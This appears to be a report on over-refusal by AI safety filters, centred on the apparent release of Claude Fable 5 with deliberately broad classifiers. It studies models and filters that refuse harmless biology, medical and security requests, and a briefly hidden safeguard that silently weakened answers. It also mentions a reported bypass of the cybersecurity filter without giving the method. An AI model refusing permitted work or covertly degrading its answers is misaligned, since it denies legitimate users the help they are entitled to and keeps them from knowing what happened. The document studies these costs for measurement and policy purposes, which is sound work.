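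Contrastive refinement worked less well when Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Compared with further training with correct labels, it did better on OR-Bench and slightly better on XSTest, but slightly worse on the three other over-refusal tests, and it gave more unsafe responses. Lu and colleagues designed the method for models without earlier refusal training, which may explain the weaker results.

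All these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and several of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may improve less. Qwen3-8B, from 2025, refused 15.6% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before extra training, 14.0% after further training with correct labels, and 13.9% after GOAL.

### Can the model tell the prompts apart?

Chen and colleagues also plotted hidden states in two dimensions. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful formed separate groups at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but overlapped more and more in later layers. The plot reduces the thousands of numbers in each hidden state to two, so groups that overlap in it can still be easy to separate using the full hidden states.

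The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on the full hidden states. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 86% of the time at layer 13 and 68% at layer 29, compared with 50% for guessing, so the distinction weakens in later layers but doesn't disappear. Lu and colleagues report that automatic clustering sorted fewer than 76% of prompts correctly at any layer. That probably understates what the model represents, because a clustering algorithm isn't told which difference to look for.

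Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate refusal by copying parameters from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Copying the feed-forward parameters, which process each word separately, from every layer made the second model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. When they copied only those from layers 8 to 11, it refused 13 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one. The smaller copy may have transferred a weaker tendency to refuse, which would affect the most obviously harmful prompts first, so the result doesn't establish that developers can keep the correct refusals and remove the mistaken ones.

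### Specialist requests

Models plausibly refuse requests from people defending computer systems because those requests resemble harmful ones. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of the students' prompts a model would refuse. A classifier using a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an accepted one 83% of the time. For a classifier using only alarming terms and claims of authorisation, the figure was 57%, partly because few prompts contained either. Of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, an average of 33% were also refused, compared with 12% of the ten closest to an accepted prompt. But Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the refused prompts were also close to harmful examples in the models' training data.

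Neither refusal triggers nor gradient coupling predicts that a model will refuse a specialist request unlike anything in the harmful training data. For example, a list of a child's symptoms from a rare metabolic disorder shares little wording with a request for a weapon. Its gradient may also overlap little with those of harmful examples, since Chen and colleagues found little overlap for ordinary prompts.

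The maths problems suggest another possible cause. They contain no harmful wording, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of them. It refused only 57% of the requests from Koala, which draws partly on Alpaca. The model may have learned to answer prompts that looked like its Alpaca examples and refuse the rest. The triggers would have removed this shortcut, because they look like the harmful prompts but have helpful answers.

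If so, the model might refuse an unusual specialist request because it doesn't resemble the prompts the model learned to answer. This is speculative, since none of the training experiments tested specialist requests. The effect also depends on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of having the model imitate written responses, the version trained with Alpaca refused no maths problems.

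Refusals don't have to spread through a whole specialist field. *BioTIER* compared 52 leading models and found that models can refuse more high-risk biology requests without refusing more biology requests in general. Some specialist refusals also don't come from refusal training, because a company's filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. This happened often in Wintermute and colleagues' tests.

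## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released with deliberately broad filters?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters of this kind, deliberately set so broadly that they block many harmless requests. It released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time. The two share the same underlying model, but anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has some of the filters removed, went only to a small group of vetted organisations. Mythos 5 would be the natural baseline for measuring how much the filters reduce performance, but independent testers had no access to it, so they usually compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

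### Why Anthropic chose broad filters

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-funded groups might want help with very risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for the task. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

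Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes another warning sign. Six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any specialist team. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

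At launch, Anthropic said "most" biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. In August, it described the same filter as blocking almost all biology queries. A broad filter is quicker to build because it doesn't have to distinguish a medical student's question from a weapon designer's. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That estimate seems reasonable, since a more precise biology filter arrived 59 days after launch.

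Anthropic made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In a later post, the company sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block |
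| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, reading activity logs | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

Anthropic argues that a wide margin also limits the damage from a minor bypass of a filter, because the bypass unlocks only requests in the margin, which are mostly harmless.

The filters provided protection. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. An automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. These results don't show how much of the protection came from making the filters broad, because neither test included a version of Fable 5 with narrower filters.

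### What happens to a flagged request

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. When developers' own software uses Fable 5 through its programming interface (API), the system blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback model.

This default explains a result that puzzled Okonkwo and colleagues, who ran their medical tests through the API. They had expected Opus 4.8 to answer the flagged questions, but all 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5. On one set of specialist exam questions, 266 of the 305 refusals were empty. The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, presumably because a filter stopped those answers partway through.

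The harm a false positive does therefore depends on where the user encounters it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the system got 93.2% right when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure.

The same change lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.2 points, to 74.9%. A developer building a tool for scientists would have found Fable 5 unusable without a fallback, but one who looked only at the index could easily conclude that the refusals hardly mattered.

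For many medical questions, falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces accuracy only slightly. In Okonkwo and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of the licensing-exam questions right, and Fable 5 got 96.6% of those it answered. The gap was much larger on specialist questions with clinical images. Opus 4.8 scored 62.3%, while Fable 5 scored 80.2% on the questions it answered and would still have scored about 74% if its refusals had counted as wrong. A user whose image question falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, but it may be considerably less likely to be correct.

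After a flagged message switches a conversation in the apps to Opus, it stays there unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The flagged message may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. The filters also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

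### Complaints from biologists and security professionals

Complaints began within a day. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) also reported a complaint from Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Almost every session on his account in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message, including one where he typed only "hello!". He said no files or code had been loaded. Something else attached to his account may have triggered the filter, but nobody has established the cause.

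*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider article, describes a switch after simple questions about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch on 10 June but got a normal answer the next day. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter overnight.

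Security professionals had similar problems. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force team, said that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the filter. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so by its own standard the filter should not have blocked that request.

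These reports show which kinds of harmless requests the filters caught, but not how often, because people rarely post about a question that got a normal answer. An anonymous tester tried to measure the rate more systematically in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5's filter blocked |
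|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked was about natural selection in giraffes.

With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between school biology and virology, but not the gap between biology and mathematics. The computer security result may not contradict the complaints, because exam questions cover concepts and the cybersecurity filter may react mainly to practical tasks and code. The tester's overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many of the eight subjects were close to biology.

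### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help with building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate protections. At first, this safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers to flagged requests without notifying the user, rather than sending those requests to Opus. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

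A false positive here would have resembled the damage from a denoiser, because the user would have had no sign that the answer was worse. Researchers testing models would also have struggled to tell whether a poor result came from Fable 5 or from the safeguard.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported strong criticism from AI researchers, some of whom usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

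Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quotes, describes a real conflict between openness and precision. Attackers can test a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader. They learn less from a hidden filter, so developers can make it narrow enough to cause very few false positives. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. More users would therefore lose access to Fable 5 on some requests, but they would know when this happened.

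### Suspension and a stricter filter

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Ordinary users could not use the model for 19 days, a greater loss of availability than any of its filters caused.

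By then, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. This affected programmers, a different group from those affected by the biology filter. Programmers are a large part of Fable 5's market, and most have no professional interest in hacking.

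Anthropic also said that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could do the same work. If so, the extra false positives provided little direct protection against attackers. They may still have been worthwhile for users if the government would otherwise have kept the controls in place.

### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to allow and block, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

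Most of the benefit went to students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that the company was working on separate access for verified researchers.

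The 85% drop is an average over all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't apply to each kind of user. Suppose the old filter redirected 1,000 biology requests, of which 850 were about health or coursework and 150 were about virology or drug design. If the new filter allowed the 850 and still redirected the 150, fallbacks would drop by 85%, but virologists would be redirected as often as before.

The figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier catches dangerous requests. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. That is reassuring, but without measured trigger rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from catching fewer dangerous requests.

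In the autumn, Anthropic still advised on its help page against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research. It also told people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. As of September, Anthropic's false-positive rates were lowest for biology, copying of the model's abilities, and AI development. This implies that cybersecurity, where Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, had become the least precise category.

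Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before Fable writes anything, to discourage people from probing the filter. It does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity filter blocks at that stage. If a blocked request falls back to Opus, Anthropic charges separately for Opus's answer. A vaccine researcher may therefore pay for a request that Fable never answered.

### What the published percentages count

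Several small percentages describe Anthropic's filters, but they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a filter triggered at least once | All Fable 5 sessions in early data |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden AI-development safeguard would affect | All Fable 5 traffic, as an estimate |
| 0.05% | Requests flagged by an earlier weapons filter | Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |

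The first figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, which also expresses it as more than 95% of sessions having no fallback. The second comes from the original system card. The third describes the narrower filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested six months before the launch, not Fable 5.

A session can contain many requests, so a rate per session is usually higher than a rate per request. Suppose that every session has $n$ requests and that a share $s$ of sessions contain at least one fallback. The share $q$ of requests that fall back must then satisfy

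$$\frac{s}{n} \le q \le s$$

The lower limit applies if each affected session has a single fallback, and the upper limit if every request in those sessions falls back. With $s = 5\%$ and 100 requests per session, $q$ could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The same filter could therefore have a fallback rate of 5% per session and 0.05% per request.

Neither rate is necessarily better. The session rate comes closer to the loss for a programmer whose long task stops at a single flagged step, but it may exaggerate the loss for someone who asks unrelated questions in one long chat. The request rate can also understate the loss in the apps, because after one switch, Opus also answers the later questions, including those that would not have triggered a filter.

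A fallback rate also differs from a false-positive rate because it includes every trigger, whether the request was harmless or came from an attacker. If attacks are rare, nearly all fallbacks are false positives and the two rates are close. But Anthropic says it has seen large-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities by collecting their answers, and those could account for a noticeable share of the triggers.

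Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a case where a classifier blocks content it is not meant to block. Its biology classifier is meant to block dual-use research, so Anthropic would count it as correct to redirect a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, even though an overseer who knew the researcher was genuine would count it as a mistake. By Anthropic's definition, the false-positive rate could fall to zero even if the classifier still redirected every virologist's requests to Opus.

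A biologist cannot tell from any of these figures how often the filter would redirect her own work. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, and the filters triggered in all of those and in 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 4%. That fits Anthropic's figure, but the biologist's own rate would be 100%. Vals AI did find that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Other evaluators' overall rates depended on the mix of tasks. Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, a broad test of economically useful work. It fell back on about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, where the filter often flagged science questions.

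The session rate can improve because the filter drives people away. If half the biologists in the example stopped using Fable 5 and everyone else stayed, the overall rate would fall from about 4% to 2.5% with no change to the filter.

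## When is blocking harmless inputs worth the cost?

A filter that redirects every biologist's requests can still be worth having if the misuse it prevents would be bad enough. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$, answering a harmful request does harm $H$, and blocking a legitimate one costs $C$. Answering has an expected cost of $pH$ and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, so blocking is better when

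$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $C$, the threshold is about 0.01%. A company should then block a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless, even though this means blocking 4,999 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions. In this table, 1 is the cost of refusing an ordinary legitimate request.

| Situation | $C$ | $H$ | Block if $p$ is above |
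|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Fallback that keeps 90% of the value for legitimate users and 20% of the help for attackers | 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.00125% |
| Attackers have an 80% chance of getting the same help elsewhere | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Attackers can certainly get the same help elsewhere | 1 | 0 | Never block |
| The refusal ruins a project worth 100 times as much as an ordinary request | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

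Falling back to a weaker model lowers $C$ because the user still gets an answer, and this can justify a wider filter. But attackers get an answer too, so the fallback prevents less harm than a refusal would. If it halves both $C$ and $H$, the threshold doesn't change. The filter should widen only if the weaker model is nearly as good for legitimate users and much worse for attackers.

That is plausible for everyday health questions but less so for drug design. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback because it has less biological capability than Fable 5, which makes it less useful to both weapon designers and pharmacologists.

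### How well does anyone know p, H and C?

For a rare group, $p$ is mostly guesswork. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of a group's requests are harmful, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen requests from the group and find none harmful. If the group sends one request in a thousand, they would need to search through about 30 million requests to find that many. Reviewers would also miss some attackers because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

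The rule requires a best estimate of $p$. If developers use the highest plausible value instead, they will block small groups more than large ones because they know less about the small groups.

$H$ should include only the harm that blocking prevents. Anthropic applies this principle in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would be rated severe, on the assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

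By that standard, blocking requests to find flaws that other models can also find prevents almost no harm. Anthropic still blocks many of these requests because its classifier cannot reliably distinguish them from requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This safety margin is reasonable because of the classifier's limits, so the margin should shrink as the classifier improves.

$H$ also varies between inputs to the same system. Guerin and colleagues note that a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is in more danger than one that misreads a limit of 30 as 20. A monitor should therefore reject a doubtful reading more readily when the sign might be a stop sign.

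$C$ can be small on average but large for a few people. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, compares Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. If the whole loss fell on one specialty that made up 1% of the tasks, Fable would score 70 percentage points lower than Mythos in that specialty.

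Blocking may also harm the same people again with every request. In late August, almost three weeks after the more precise biology filter arrived, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus models. A student loses very little from a weaker answer to one question, but a researcher whose project needs 200 connected steps may lose the whole project at the first refusal. Adding up 200 small losses would therefore understate the damage.

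### When a false positive is itself dangerous

So far, $C$ has been lost time or a worse answer, but some false positives put people in danger. Guerin and colleagues' drone has a monitor that re-examines each landing site at full resolution and rejects any that seems to contain part of a road or building. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone parachutes down wherever it is.

Let $q$ be the probability that the parachute brings the drone down somewhere dangerous. If landing safely is all that matters, the monitor should reject the last remaining site only when

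$$p > q$$

where $p$ is the probability that the site is dangerous. If $q$ is 30%, rejecting a site with a 10% risk triples the danger. However harmful a bad landing would be, it doesn't affect the threshold, because the same harm is possible either way.

The researchers tested the monitor on 420 aerial images, most of them altered with fog, blur or other disturbances. The monitor seemed to remove about 80% of the danger when they scored each candidate site separately, but it removed only about a third when they scored the place where the drone finally landed. Only the second method counted the danger of wrongly rejecting a good site when there might be no other.

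On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason might be hit from behind. The driving experiment could not have shown this problem, because its safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian.

Refusing to help someone repair a computer system can be dangerous too, because the flaw stays unfixed for longer. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested often refused such requests. The danger depends on whether the defender can get help elsewhere and how soon an attacker finds the flaw. Anthropic accepts the general point, saying the security community has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

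Anthropic's filters don't always follow the company's own categories. In July, its list of benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow included taking malicious software apart to see how it works. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* was warning users of the company's generally available models that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. A hospital trying to understand an attack in progress would need that help immediately.

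Frequent false alarms can also weaken protection by changing how people behave. Suppose an automatic brake would prevent 50% of certain crashes, but 40% of drivers find it so annoying that they switch it off. If those drivers are no more or less likely to crash than others, the brake prevents only 30%. A less sensitive brake that prevents 40% would be safer if everyone left it on. Even people who leave a system on may start to ignore its alarms, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Chatbot users usually can't switch off the company's filter, but they can move to another model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

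### Accepting high costs to prevent a catastrophe

Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and refusing a legitimate biology question costs $10 of a researcher's time ($C$). If answering a harmful request raised the chance of a pandemic by only one in 100 million, the expected harm ($H$) would be $100,000, or 10,000 times $C$. Anthropic makes a similar argument without numbers. It accepted many false positives because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

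Blocking a harmless input is also easier to undo than allowing a dangerous one. A company can relax a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a pathogen after it has spread. It therefore makes sense to start with an overly strict filter when a new model's abilities are poorly understood.

But nobody can measure a probability of one in 100 million. If the true figure is ten times lower, the threshold rises to 0.1%, and many blocked requests should have gone through. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of how Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risk, objects that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. It recommends that outsiders verify the main claims. Biologists have a particular interest in this, since their legitimate requests get blocked if the estimate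 is too high.

Blocking harmless inputs can also lead to deaths. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a filter delays a drug like that by a year, people who would have benefited may die. A calculation that includes deaths from misuse but measures blocked research only in wasted hours will be biased towards blocking.

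### Is it fair to make a small group pay?

The expected-cost rule adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them, so a million people losing a minute each counts the same as a hundred people losing a month's work each. The second outcome seems worse, especially if the same hundred people lose out every time while everyone else gets the protection without noticing those losses.

Small groups also have little power to change this, because a company can easily overlook losses that barely affect its averages or revenue. That is a reason to make the losses visible even when the filter is justified.

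One reply is that society already asks more of people whose work is dangerous. Laboratories that handle deadly viruses accept inspections and locked doors, and a virologist can reasonably expect some extra checks from an AI company too. This reply is much weaker for the parents of a sick child. Fable 5 refused almost every case in a test about diagnosing rare diseases. There is no obvious reason to think that people with such questions are more likely than others to be making weapons, and the filter blocks their requests only because it is inaccurate.

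A company could account for fairness by giving extra weight to losses that fall repeatedly on the same people. If it counted a virologist's losses five times over, the threshold for blocking would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%. The filter would then allow some more requests, but it would still block those with a 1% chance of being harmful. When the possible harm is catastrophic, fairness will therefore rarely be a reason to remove a filter altogether, though it is a better reason to spend money on reducing the burden on the people affected.

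Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, from July 2026, offered credits for using Claude and said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. An exemption is more useful to a virologist than credits, which make the model cheaper but don't unblock any requests.

### Asking for more information

A company can also lower the cost by finding out more about a request before blocking it. Checks help only if legitimate users pass them more often than attackers do:

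$$\text{odds of harm after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests about growing viruses (0.1%) are harmful, and that the model asks each user to explain their purpose. If 90% of legitimate users and 45% of attackers give a convincing answer, the share of harmful requests among those that pass falls only to 0.05%, still five times the 0.01% threshold. Asking takes little effort, but attackers can easily lie, so a question works better when the answer includes something the model can check, such as a file showing that a protein is harmless.

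A model can give a partial answer without knowing who is asking. It could explain how a vaccine produces immunity but leave out the conditions for growing the virus. Like a fallback, this helps if the omitted part matters much more to attackers than to most legitimate users. Someone who makes vaccines, however, would need those conditions too. An attacker might also get the omitted details by asking a series of questions that each look harmless.

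Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they are slow and expensive. If a service received 100 million requests a day and flagged 0.1% of them, reviewing the 100,000 flagged requests at five minutes each would be full-time work for about 1,000 people. A programmer in the middle of a task may also not be able to wait for a review. Reviewing each person or organisation once is far cheaper than reviewing every request.

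### Verified access

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes such a system for biology, modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank verifies a customer's identity at the start and then watches for suspicious patterns. The proposal's first tier establishes who a researcher is and which institution is accountable for them, and two more tiers screen the model's outputs and monitor behaviour over time. Monitoring can catch gradual misuse by an approved user, which identity checks alone would miss, and the identity checks make it possible to trace that misuse to a person. The proposal relies on checks that research institutions already carry out, such as hiring, training and biosafety review.

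Anthropic's programme for security professionals works in a similar way. As of October 2026, it offers three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and gives each applicant the highest level their information supports. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government.

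Approved organisations must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access. They can work on their own code and systems, but need separate approval to do security work for customers. Companies that want to build a product such as a scanner on these models can only register their interest for now. Under an earlier version of the rules, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, organisations also could not use the application to unlock prohibited activities such as writing ransomware.

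Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In August, the company was still working with the US government to arrange their access to Mythos models. By mid-November, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2. Mythos users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

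OpenAI has a comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It considers the institutions' biosafety and security controls, among other things. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit customers to the institutionally authorised research described in their approved application. The permitted uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised scientific education.

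### Who is left out?

Individuals can apply to Anthropic's security programme, but only for Defense Access and only if they have a paid plan. This affects independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software, and people who earn rewards by reporting flaws. Someone who does the same work for a large company could apply for more access.

Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic might therefore turn down a hospital's security team because of the country it works in, even if its staff are trustworthy. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Data retention may exclude others, such as firms that have promised their clients confidentiality, although some customers that already have exemptions can keep them.

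In biology, OpenAI's requirement for a service agreement favours established institutions. A small laboratory may have neither an agreement nor a biosafety office to vouch for it, and a self-taught student has no supervisor to do so.

Verification can even make things worse for legitimate users who don't qualify. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests about growing viruses, 100 are harmful. Suppose verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests but only one of the harmful ones.

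| Users | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Verified | 79,920 | 1 | 0.00125% |
| Unverified | 19,980 | 99 | 0.49% |

With a threshold of 0.01%, the company should now answer the verified users, which is a large improvement for most researchers. But an unverified request is now almost five times as likely to be harmful, so the case for blocking it is stronger. The remaining legitimate users may also find it harder to get their complaints heard, because their best-connected colleagues are no longer affected.

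A company can help some researchers who have no institution by accepting other evidence, such as a reference from a professional body or a record of published work. But patients and their families aren't doing research and have no institution to vouch for them. A parent listing a child's symptoms needs a classifier that can recognise a medical question.

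## How should these costs be measured and reported?

Developers have to test a classifier on many rare but legitimate questions to find out whether it recognises them. An average over all traffic is too coarse to show this. Developers should measure the classifier's performance separately for each group of legitimate users and publish the results in enough detail for people in that group to work out how it affects them.

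### Naming the groups

The first step is to list the legitimate groups and situations that the mechanism might harm. For a chatbot's filter, the list could include patients with unusual illnesses, people who write in languages with little text online, and people whose work sounds dangerous, such as virologists and malware analysts. Complaints about earlier versions are a good source of entries.

Engineers who build camera-based systems already make a similar list when they analyse hazards. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* sorts the hazards into several kinds, including sensor faults, changes in weather or light, and familiar objects that look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer pictures. The survey recommends testing a monitor against every threat on the list, because it may catch errors better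 under some threats than others. Engineers can use the same list to look for false alarms. For each entry, they collect cases that the base system handles correctly and count how many the monitor rejects.

Developers should choose the groups they will report on before they see any results. If they sort finished results into fifty groups, a few will probably look terrible by chance. They can also hide poor results for one group by merging it into a larger one.

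It is hard to prove after a test that the criteria for success were set before the results were known. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe software that checks plans for editing human genomes and allows each plan, flags it for review or refuses it. They recorded their success criteria in locked files, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the criteria came first, because the note saying so is in the same files. Filing the criteria with an outside body before testing would settle the question.

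### How many cases are enough?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
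| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an anonymous tester, found that Fable 5's filter blocked none of 15 computer security questions. The first row applies to this result, which is therefore compatible with a filter that blocks almost a fifth of such questions.

A random sample of traffic rarely contains enough requests from a small group to measure how often the filter blocks them. If a group sends one request in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 includes about 100 from that group. Even if the filter blocks none of them, the test rules out only block rates above 3%.

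Sampling each group separately takes far fewer requests. With ten groups, 300 requests from each makes 3,000 in all. Developers can still calculate an overall average by weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic.

Realistic requests are harder to get, and exam questions are a poor substitute. Logs from a product that already has a filter will contain too few requests from people who gave up on the product. Members of the group can supply requests from their own recent work, including the accompanying files.

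Even when a small test finds failures, the estimated failure rate is very uncertain. With 5 failures in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

When developers test many groups, chance will make some look better or worse than they are. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests in each of 20 groups, and developers test 100 requests per group. The worst group will show a rate of about 9% on average. Developers should therefore test that group again with fresh requests before concluding that the filter treats it differently. To be 95% confident that all 20 groups have rates below 1%, they need about 600 legitimate requests per group with none blocked, instead of the 300 needed for a single group.

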